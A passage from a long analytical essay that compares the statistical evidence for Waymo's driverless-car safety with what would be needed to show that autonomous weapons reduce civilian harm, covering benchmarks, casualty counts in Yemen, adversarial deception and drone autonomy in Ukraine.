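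But these researchers used Waymo's mileage figures and crash records that began as Waymo's own reports. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, but Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion, since if its cars were no safer, Waymo would have to overstate the distance more than fivefold to produce an 82 per cent reduction. Missing or misclassified crashes matter more for the serious category, where ten extra crashes would more than quadruple the count.

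The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22 per cent of 736 crashes met that standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. However, the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small.

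IIHS also had to rely on mileage provided by Waymo, and could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because none of them provided theirs. A crash count is weak evidence about safety without the distance driven. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company was also putting more cars on the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results agree with the finding that driverless cars have relatively few crashes at intersections, but they can't show whether the cars crash less often.

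The other main criticism is about where the cars drive. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that analysts point to the small number of severe crashes and to the cars' use of only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its main cities have no appreciable snow. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that were not touched.

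Some harm falls outside those limits. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that entered a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in a traffic lane. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo. The journalists still thought the company's safety claims were consistent with what they found. Of 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, 48 began when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In the crashes where the Waymo had made a mistake, it had nearly always been too cautious.

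Part of Waymo's reduction in injuries could come from having no driver to hurt, especially when the taxi has no passenger. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction. That is a good answer, though it doesn't measure how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

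Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, wrote *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He called the claim that Waymo was already saving lives disingenuous, and estimated that at that pace it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo has since expanded well beyond that pace, but his point about deaths still holds. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for injuries on the kinds of street where Waymo operates, but not yet for deaths, other roads or other companies.

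### The same arithmetic for a weapon

Suppose soldiers attack a wrong target in 1 engagement in 100, an invented figure that covers only misidentification, not collateral harm. If an autonomous weapon completes 300 engagements without attacking a wrong target, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below the human one. An army might complete that many in a single campaign. If the weapon makes one mistake, it needs about 475 engagements to reach the same confidence.

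The test, which requires 300 engagements without error, is also very likely to reject a good weapon. A machine that makes half as many mistakes as people, or 1 in every 200 engagements, would pass only about 22 per cent of the time.

To show that the weapon has halved the error rate, researchers would have to count errors on both sides. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of engagements needed on each side is about

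n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If people attack the wrong target in 1 per cent of engagements (p₁ = 0.01) and machines in 0.5 per cent (p₂ = 0.005), researchers would need about 4,700 engagements by each to show the difference at 95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power. They would expect about 47 wrong targets among the engagements by people and 23 among those by machines. As with cars, a larger improvement would be easier to show. Researchers would need about 1,100 engagements in each group for a weapon that cut errors by 90 per cent, and about 35,000 for one that cut them by 20 per cent.

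Measuring the human error rate accounts for half of the evidence needed. If researchers already knew that rate exactly, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only about 1,240 engagements by the machine. Road safety researchers are close to that position, because IIHS could compare Waymo's 50 million miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Nobody has published a comparable record of attacks by humans.

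Riesen's argument requires only that a weapon perform as well as people, but showing this may take as much evidence as showing that it performs better. No test can prove that two rates are equal, so researchers have to choose a margin and show that the machine is not worse by more than that. Kalra and Paddock mention this method as an option for cars. If the weapon and people both have an error rate of 1 in 100, it would take about 4,900 engagements by each to show that the weapon's rate is no higher than 1.5 in 100, and nearly 20,000 by each to show that it is no higher than 1.25.

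### Why engagements are harder to count than miles

All these figures assume that each trial is independent. Waymo's miles aren't fully independent, because its cars share software, but the cars encounter different people on different streets every day. Attacks often come in clusters. If twenty drones search the same village on the same afternoon and their software misidentifies farm tools as rifles, they may all make the same mistake.

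Statisticians can correct for this if they know how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose engagements on both sides come in groups of 20, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The required number then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, from 4,700 to about 13,600 on each side. A commander would learn even less about the weapon's next mission in a town from 300 error-free attacks on tanks in open desert.

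The outcome of an attack is also harder to establish than that of a crash. A serious crash usually leads to a police report, an insurance claim or a hospital record. After an attack, the attacker may not control the ground, the explosion may have destroyed the evidence, and the dead may carry nothing that shows whether they were fighters. If investigators discover only half of the wrong targets in each group, the observed rates fall to 0.5 and 0.25 per cent, and the required number of engagements roughly doubles to 9,400.

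Uneven detection is worse because it can make a machine look safer than it is. Suppose investigators find every wrong target that soldiers attack, because the soldiers see what they have done and report it, but only half of those that machines attack. A machine as dangerous as the soldiers would then appear to make half as many errors. Data from more engagements would not correct this, and would make people more confident in the wrong answer. In road safety, the main known bias makes self-driving cars look worse compared with human drivers, because drivers leave many crashes unreported while companies must report even minor ones. Researchers have estimates of this gap that they can use to adjust for it.

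Software updates add another difficulty, because a changed machine may have a different error rate. Strictly speaking, the count of miles should restart with each update. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few per version for a reliable result. It notes that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers studying automatic braking have long combined systems from several manufacturers. Combining versions is a reasonable way to assess whether Waymo's cars have reduced injuries so far, but it can't show that the next version is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to show that.

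An army would also have to choose between judging each software version separately and combining their results, but with far fewer trials. If it updated a weapon every month and used each version 300 times, the most it could show is that a version was better than a benchmark of 1 mistake in 100 uses, and only if that version made no mistakes. Combining versions would give it more trials, but the army may have changed the software because the enemy had learnt to deceive the old version. Results from the old version may then be a poor guide to how the new one performs against the enemy's current tactics.

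### Whether Ukraine has ended the shortage of data

Both armies in Ukraine have filmed huge numbers of drone attacks since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so some kinds of combat data are plentiful. Engineers can use this footage to train software to recognise tanks, trenches and artillery, and to test how well it does this despite smoke, snow and camouflage.

However, footage of an attack is not enough to verify its outcome. The camera on an exploding drone stops working on impact. A second drone may film the result, but its footage often can't show whether a person in a doorway was a soldier in civilian clothes, and it can't show who was in the cellar. Selection is also a problem, because a unit that gets credit for confirmed hits has good reason to keep film of a burning vehicle and very little reason to keep film of a mistake.

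Civilian casualty records have the opposite gap, because human rights monitors can document civilians killed by drones but don't know how many attacks the drones carried out. Similarly, the public knows about the crashes of other driverless car companies but not how many miles their cars have driven. To calculate an error rate for drones, someone would have to match the monitors' cases to a complete list of attacks, which the armies have good military reasons to keep secret.

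Most of the footage also shows weapons under human control. A pilot usually steers the drone and picks the target, even if software guides the last part of the flight. The footage therefore can't show how often machines make mistakes, but it could help to measure how often people do. Investigators could draw 5,000 attacks at random from complete unit records, including the ones that went badly, and try to establish who or what each one hit. If people made a mistake in 1 attack in 100, the sample would put their error rate between about 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. That would be a far better benchmark than any now public, provided that the investigators could settle most of the doubtful cases. No such audit appears to have been published.

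### What simulation and range tests can add

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests for cars because test driving on roads would never provide enough evidence of safety before release. Waymo's researchers have used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

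Weapon developers could do the same with known attacks on wrong targets and see whether their software would have fired. The results would be relevant to Arkin's and Work's claims about human error, but they would show only which human mistakes the software avoids. To find the mistakes it adds, testers would also have to run it on a large sample of cases in which people correctly attacked or held back. Cases of holding back may be the hardest to find, since a soldier who decides not to shoot often leaves no record.

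On a firing range, testers know what every target is because they put it there, so they can check each outcome. They can repeat the trial thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can also test the machine and human crews on the same targets, so that neither gets easier cases, although the crews aren't afraid of dying as they might be in combat.

Such tests are better at exposing a bad weapon than at proving that a weapon is safe. If a weapon attacks five wrong targets in 100 trials, its error rate is almost certainly above 1 in 100, since a weapon with that rate would make five or more errors in fewer than one in 200 such tests. If it fails on a test range that is easier than a battlefield, an army has good reason to reject it at once. Passing is much weaker evidence, because even 4,700 good results predict the error rate in battle only if the range has the same mixture of fighters,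 civilians, decoys and bad weather, and the enemy will try to make battle conditions different.

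## Safer than whom: baselines and the counting of civilian harm

Researchers had to estimate Waymo's benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and a different method would have produced a different number. Premise 2 is that the human benchmark is the right one. People can examine how researchers built the driving benchmark and argue for another, but nobody has published the figures needed to build one for war.

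### How researchers build a road benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis operate, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

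People crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones, so Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its taxis drive most. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Judging the San Francisco taxis against Phoenix drivers would show a 66 per cent reduction instead of 90 per cent. A national average is an even rougher guide. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) warns that national figures also differ from a company's own in vehicle age and in what counts as a severe crash. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

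The last step corrects for unreported crashes. The federal road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes don't reach the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Researchers therefore divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that people in its cities may report more or fewer crashes. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so any that the police missed make human drivers look safer than they are.

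### Which human driver

The benchmark covers everyone who drives in those places, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo chose it to measure how its taxis affect road safety as it is now. That is the right comparison for a government that wants to know what would happen if the taxis replaced a typical mix of drivers, but a careful driver can't use it to work out whether she would be safer in a Waymo.

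Waymo also compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. This is a harder test than comparison with the average driver, because a car could beat the average by never being drunk, while reacting no better than a sober person would. In that case, a device that stops drunk people from starting their cars might save many of the same lives. But researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

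Drivers of new cars are easier to study, because insurers know the age of the cars they cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Di Lillo and colleagues' research on insurance claims, which found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of new cars. It had 88 and 86 per cent fewer property damage claims, respectively.

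These figures imply that people in new cars cause roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Waymo's lead over both groups is so large that the choice of benchmark hardly matters. The choice would matter for a car only 10 per cent safer than the average driver, like the one in Kalra and Groves's early scenario, because that car would be more dangerous than a new car driven by a person.

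A robotaxi ride may also replace a ride with a professional driver. Waymo says that no public data allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers. This gap is small compared with the gaps in military data, because researchers at least know what they would need to count.

### Two counts of the same air campaign

American forces bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, from 15 March to 6 May 2025. In August 2026 the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, reported the civilian deaths to Congress in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. The department concluded that three strikes had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents. For one of the three strikes, near the city of Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its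 text reverses the two numbers. Only the table's figures are consistent with the total of 153 deaths.

Most independent counts are higher than the Pentagon's. The Yemen Data Project, which has tracked air raids in the country for a decade, found at least 238 civilians killed. The monitoring group Airwars found at least 224, according to Middle East Eye. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights visited several of the sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives and witnesses. It counted 208 deaths in its report *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). But ACLED, a research group that records political violence worldwide, counted only 131, fewer than the Pentagon did, according to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*.

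The official and independent figures are close for the worst attacks. The department counted 80 dead in the strike on the Ras Isa fuel port, and the Yemen Data Project counted 84. The department and Airwars both counted 68 dead in Saada, where the bombs hit a migrant detention centre. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over which other strikes killed civilians. Airwars lists an attack on four homes near Sanaa on 27 April that reportedly killed at least 11 people, eight of them children. The department's three confirmed strikes don't include it, though it may be one of the 15 still under assessment.

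The department begins with a report of harm, which may come from its own forces, the press or a charity. If staff find an American operation that could have caused the harm, they compare the report with flight plans, video and intelligence that outsiders can't see, and decide whether it is "more likely than not" that civilians died. They don't count people who had lost their legal protection by taking part in the fighting. The investigators of the three Yemen strikes neither visited the sites nor interviewed witnesses, because the area was contested. Staff have the best information about what the aircraft did, but they can miss deaths that nobody reports in enough detail to match with a strike.

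Airwars' *Methodology* describes how its researchers search local news and social media every day for claims of civilian harm, then grade each incident. An incident is "confirmed" only if a force accepts responsibility. It is "fair" if at least two credible sources report it and the accused force was probably active nearby, "weak" if only one source reports it, and "contested" if more than one force may be to blame. Airwars bases its main estimate on confirmed and fair incidents. For all American strikes in Yemen since 2009, Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* gave a range of 443 to 642 civilian deaths, of which American forces had confirmed 13 at the time.

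Airwars can find deaths that the military has overlooked, but it often can't verify them. Some of its reports from Yemen rely on a health ministry in the Houthi-held capital, and in one case a source blamed a failed Houthi missile for the damage. Airwars can also miss deaths that nobody posts about. So neither its count nor the military's is a neutral standard for checking the other.

### Deaths per what

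The number of attacks is just as uncertain. The Department of War's report doesn't give the number of American strikes in Yemen. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 and ACLED counted 461. A Pentagon spokesman said that American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets by the campaign's forty-fifth day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Struck Over 1,000 Houthi Targets in Renewed Campaign*. The official figures give at most 0.15 civilian deaths per target, while the Yemen Data Project's figures give 0.70 per strike. An autonomous weapon that killed 0.4 civilians per attack would look much worse than people by the first measure and much better by the second.

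Even a published number of strikes may not help, because a strike isn't a fixed unit. During the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition counted one bomb on one vehicle as a strike, but it also counted dozens of bombs dropped on a compound by several aircraft as a single strike. Measuring harm per hour of patrol would at least account for restraint, though armies seldom publish those hours either. A soldier who watches a suspect for an hour and decides not to shoot adds an hour of patrol without adding to the count of engagements.

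Political decisions can also change the count. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of dismantling the institutions that protect civilians. If fewer people investigate, the official death toll may fall even though the same number of civilians die. The human record that a machine has to beat would then understate civilian deaths.

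Researchers cannot adjust any of these figures the way Waymo adjusts for streets. To match attacks by people with attacks by machines, they would have to know how many civilians were near each target, how urgent the attack was and what the attackers could see. A low death rate could result from careful crews or from most targets being in the desert.

### How civilians come to be killed

Supporters of autonomous weapons often assume that civilians die because soldiers mistake them for fighters. A 2018 report by the analyst Larry Lewis for the American research organisation CNA partly supports this. It attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy of women and children, believing they were preventing an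 attack.

A 2026 Lawfare article gave a similar figure, based on more than 2,000 incidents, but stated it as half of the *incidents* in Afghanistan. The two measures can differ greatly, since one strike on a crowded place may kill more people than dozens of mistaken shootings. The figure also comes from one war, fought largely against guerrillas without uniforms, and may not hold for air campaigns such as the one in Yemen.

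The other half is collateral harm. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a study of American counterterrorism strikes, lists several ways it happens. The attackers may not notice that civilians are present, or a civilian may walk into the area after they release the weapon. The attack may set off explosives stored at the target, or planners may misjudge how much harm to expect. According to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), most of the incidents CNA analysed involved poor knowledge of the civilian surroundings, because military intelligence concentrates on the enemy.

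Software that recognises targets better would help most when a person misread what the camera showed. It might have distinguished the sickles from rifles. It could also prevent some collateral harm by spotting a child near the target in time to abort. It would not help much when the intelligence was wrong. If an informant says that a wedding party's cars belong to a militant group, a weapon can recognise the cars perfectly and still kill the guests. It also would not stop a commander who knows that civilians are present and attacks anyway.

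Half is therefore a poor estimate of the share of deaths that better recognition could prevent. Suppose that half of all incidents are misidentifications and, to invent a figure, that people misread what they saw in half of those, while bad intelligence explains the rest. A perfect recogniser would then prevent a quarter of all incidents, plus any collateral harm it could stop by detecting civilians. To replace the invented figure with a real one, researchers would need to know which stage of each decision went wrong. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) took a first step by sorting several thousand incidents into two types of misidentification and three of collateral damage.

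Policy also affects the total. In 2022 the Biden administration adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Pentagon hired about 166 people to carry it out. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the current defence secretary's reversal of that work has contributed to more civilian casualties. They cite the strike on the Saada detention centre and one on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. Whether better recognition could have prevented either strike depends on what the planners believed the buildings were and why they believed it.

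Lewis concluded that diplomats were taking "too narrow" a view by concentrating on human control at the moment of attack, according to CNA's *Latest News* page. He wanted them to judge the whole process by its results for civilians. His evidence supports this, since many of the causes of civilian harm arise well before anyone pulls a trigger. But it also weakens the case for autonomous weapons, because replacing the person who pulls the trigger leaves those causes in place.

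### The official American case

The strongest official argument for the technology takes this wider view of how civilians die. The American delegation presented it to the UN expert talks in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). The delegation compared weapons with cars directly, observing that automation could save lives by reducing car accidents and that its potential to save lives in war deserved the same attention. It then described five ways in which the technology could protect civilians:

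- Munitions could destroy or disable themselves if they miss or are no longer needed, as some anti-aircraft shells already do.
- Software could search hours of drone video for signs of civilians, hospitals and other protected places.
- Better models could predict a bomb's effects, so that planners could choose a safer weapon, aiming point or angle.
- Weapons that find and follow targets automatically could strike more accurately, with smaller warheads.
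- Robots could scout ahead of soldiers, and automatic guns could shoot down incoming rockets, so that troops would have less need to return fire in a hurry.

The third and fourth items deal with collateral harm that a better recogniser alone would not prevent. The delegation also cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy meant that fewer bombs were needed, and the same reasoning supports the small guided missiles that the paper describes, one of which carries only a 10-pound warhead.

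However, most of these examples don't require an autonomous weapon. A person chose the bridge and aimed the laser. Software can help analysts search video and help planners predict blast damage while people still decide whether to attack. The clearest exceptions are the guns that intercept rockets and a bomb that releases smaller munitions to search for tanks. The delegation showed that automation can protect civilians, but didn't estimate how many lives would depend on removing the person from the decision. The United States (2020) proposed that the UN group collect examples under the same five headings. That would have been useful, but a list of benefits could not have supplied the estimate either.

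### Compared with what alternative

An autonomous strike saved lives only if more people would have died without it. Whether they would have depends on what the army would have done instead. A person might have carried out the same strike, with or without automatic warnings about civilians. The army might also have used a slower procedure with more checks, or not attacked at all.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An army has located 1,000 rocket launchers parked in towns. It could send autonomous weapons that circle overhead and attack when their sensors detect few people nearby. These would destroy every launcher and kill 30 civilians. Pilots without those sensors would also destroy every launcher, but kill 50. Pilots with the same sensors would kill 25, because a pilot sometimes notices a person the sensors miss. Requiring a second check would reduce the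 number killed in the attacks to 15, but 200 launchers would escape, and every 100 that escaped would later kill four civilians.

| What the army does | Civilians killed in its attacks | Civilians killed by surviving launchers | Total | Lives saved by using autonomous weapons instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous strikes | 30 | 0 | 30 | – |
| Strikes by pilots alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Strikes by pilots with warnings | 25 | 0 | 25 | −5 |
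| Slower strikes with a second check | 15 | 8 | 23 | −7 |
| No strikes | 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The autonomous weapons result in 20 fewer civilian deaths than pilots alone, but five more than pilots who receive warnings. The comparison with no strikes depends on how dangerous the launchers are. If every 100 launchers would kill only one civilian, leaving them alone would result in 10 deaths, and the autonomous strikes would result in 30. An army is likely to have only a rough idea of that danger and, if it wants to attack, a reason to exaggerate it.

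Anyone claiming that a rule requiring human control leads to more deaths should compare the weapon with the best practical option the rule allows. Such a rule allows warnings and second checks. In this example, a comparison with unaided pilots would make the rule appear to cause 20 extra deaths, when an army that used warnings could obey it and save five lives. CNA has described one such aid, software that looks for protective symbols such as those on hospitals. Crews can miss these symbols because their infrared sensors don't show colour well.

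If warnings arrived too late for the pilots to react, or if the pilots ignored most of them, the autonomous weapons might instead be the best option. But if an army would not have attacked without the weapon, the proper comparison is with no strike, even if a human pilot would have killed more people.

### Whose deaths count

Road safety statistics include everyone, even a drunk driver who dies in a crash he caused. The table above leaves out the rocket crews. Arguments about autonomous weapons normally leave out combatants, and this can exclude most of the deaths. Nearly 800 people died in the American campaign in Yemen, and most were probably Houthi fighters, according to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, a summary by a Swedish conflict research programme.

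There is a good reason to count fighters' deaths separately from civilian deaths. The law of war permits attacks on fighters, and a weapon that never killed any would often be useless to an army. If fighters' deaths counted as errors, the most effective weapon would look the least safe. But leaving these deaths out treats them as if they didn't matter. If two weapons achieve the same military result, and one kills half as many conscripts because it disables vehicles after the crews have left, that should arguably count in its favour. If only civilian deaths counted, an invader's weapon could also have a perfect record while killing thousands of soldiers who were only defending their country.

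The simplest solution is to publish civilian deaths, enemy fighters' deaths and the army's own losses as three separate figures. Readers could then decide how to weigh them.

But separate figures depend on who is counted in each. Since September 2025 American forces have killed more than 200 people in attacks on boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs, according to NDTV's *US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians, Wounded 243 In 2025*. The Department of War counts no civilians among those killed in 2025. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict counts more than 100, because she regards the dead as people accused of a crime outside any armed conflict, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. If an autonomous weapon found every listed boat and hit nothing else, the department would record no civilian deaths,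 while Shiel would count everyone it killed as a civilian.

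## From cooperative roads to adversarial battlefields

A weapon could make fewer mistakes than people in every test and still make more of them in a war. Premise 3 rules this out by assuming that test results carry over to the real conditions of use. For cars, this is a fairly safe assumption within the areas where they already drive, because tomorrow's traffic there will be much like today's. In war, the enemy has good reasons to change the conditions the weapon faces.

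### Why an error rate depends on the conditions

An error rate is an average over many kinds of situation, some easy and some hard, so it changes when the mixture changes. In this invented example, a machine is better than people in clear situations and worse in confusing ones:

| | Machine's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|
| In clear situations | 0.1% | 1% |
| In confusing situations | 20% | 5% |
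| Overall in the test, where 2% of situations are confusing | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Overall in battle, where 30% are confusing | 6.1% | 2.2% |

With the same software, the machine makes fewer than half as many mistakes as people in the test but almost three times as many as people in battle. Its advantage disappears once confusing situations make up about 6 per cent of the total. A larger test with the original mixture of situations would only measure the 0.5 per cent error rate more precisely.

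Testers who recorded results for the two kinds of situation separately could recalculate the average for a different mix, much as Waymo weights its benchmark by district. But they could do this only for situations they had thought to include.

Engineers design roads to be easy to read. Signs have standard shapes and colours, and brake lights warn the driver behind. People on the road can be careless, but nearly all of them want to avoid a crash. Conditions change when a company moves into a new city or it starts to snow, but nobody is changing them to defeat the sensors, and the company can keep its cars off the road until the snow stops.

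Everyone who helps to run a spacecraft or a nuclear power plant is likewise trying to make it work safely. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre contrasts this with military systems, which exist because there is an adversary. His list of what an enemy can do to a weapon includes hacking it, feeding it false data and exploiting its predictable behaviour. An enemy who watches enough attacks, or captures a weapon intact, can learn which situations confuse it and create more of them, which is how the 2 per cent in the table rises to 30.

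### The Marines who hid from a robot

DARPA, the American military's research agency, once tested a robot for detecting people who approach a squad of soldiers. For six days a group of Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

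Scharre tells this story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* includes his comments on it. The robot had learnt to recognise people walking, but the Marines did something else. This problem is called distributional shift, where a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another kind. The robot might have scored very well if DARPA had tested it on more Marines walking normally.

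Scharre warned that the exercise did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023, and image recognition has improved since. A modern system might well notice a moving box. But the Marines needed only a day and no technical knowledge to fool the system, and an enemy army can have months and its own engineers.

The robot failed to detect people, an error that would not by itself harm civilians. But software reports a target only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and an army whose weapons kept missing disguised fighters could lower that threshold. The weapons would then detect more fighters but also attack more people and objects that only resembled fighters.

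The exercise also had no human sentry for comparison. Phil Root, the DARPA official who described it to Scharre, remembered hearing the pair under the box giggling the whole time, so a sentry would probably have caught at least those two.

### Ways to deceive a weapon

Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and hide the real ones under camouflage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, says that AI spots decoys that deceive the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition. Both claims can be true at different times, because software may recognise the decoys it has seen and fail on new ones. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their software for this reason.

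An attacker fooled by a decoy usually wastes only ammunition. Disguise is more dangerous to civilians. If soldiers make their supply trucks look like delivery vans and the other side trains its weapons to attack the disguised trucks, the weapons may also attack real delivery vans.

An enemy can also interfere with radio signals. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise. Spoofing replaces it with a false one, so a drone might calculate that it is over a military base when it is over a suburb. Ukraine's long-range drones avoid relying on satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

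The American company Skydio built an earlier reconnaissance drone that met US military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements were written for wars like the ones in Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years and used what they learnt in a new model.

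Image classifiers rely on statistical patterns in the pixels, including some that mean nothing to a person. Someone with a copy of the software can calculate a small change to an image, perhaps too faint for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Doing this with a pattern on a real vehicle is harder, because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Road signs can be altered in the same way, but few people have anything to gain from making strangers' cars crash.

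Fighters can also pass as civilians. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher Kate Devitt mentions fighters who wear no uniform, hide their weapons or travel with a child. If a fighter looks and moves exactly like a farmer, a better camera won't help tell them apart, and the weapon must either spare both men or attack both.

Devitt also imagines an enemy who intercepts a tank crew's video feed and makes it show civilians in front of a building, so that the crew will hold fire. An enemy could similarly use a recording or a cardboard figure to stop a weapon that aborts its attack when it detects children. The army using the weapon might eventually switch the safeguard off, and the weapon's good record with the safeguard on would not show how it performs without it.

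### Autonomous guidance under jamming in Ukraine

Enemy interference can also make human control worse than automation. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the pilot's link to drones within 200 to 300 metres. In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported a Ukrainian official's estimate that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming.

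With newer guidance software, the pilot marks a target before the drone comes within range of the jammer. The drone then locks onto the target visually and keeps flying towards it even if the link to the pilot fails. CSIS reports that the software raised the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The software became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on medium-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

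These figures come from interviews, partly with companies that make the software, and may be too favourable. The improvement is still large, because jamming attacks the link between the person and the machine, and a drone that no longer needs the link is harder to stop. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore can't assume that an enemy will always damage the machine's performance more than the person's.

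But "success" here means only that the drone reached a target that a person had already confirmed, whether or not that target was lawful. According to the same report, the software recognises targets well in controlled settings but becomes less precise in the complicated conditions of real war. Fog, snow, darkness and dense cities make the task harder.

The two tasks are beginning to merge. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away, which he says would have been impossible without the drone's AI software. He says the software has learnt what cars and motorcycles look like, and that if he sets a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, it adjusts to the car.

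Ukraine says that a human must make every decision to strike. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented direct control. Jamming gives armies a reason to automate the choice of target, although the good results so far have come from automating steering.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had sent it towards the station, but it selected its target there by itself, according to Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. Its software had reportedly learnt to recognise propane tanks. Ukrainian experts found small computers but no remote-control antennas in the wreckage of other Russian drones, and they recovered code that showed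 which kinds of object the software had learnt to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports, citing the *New York Times*.

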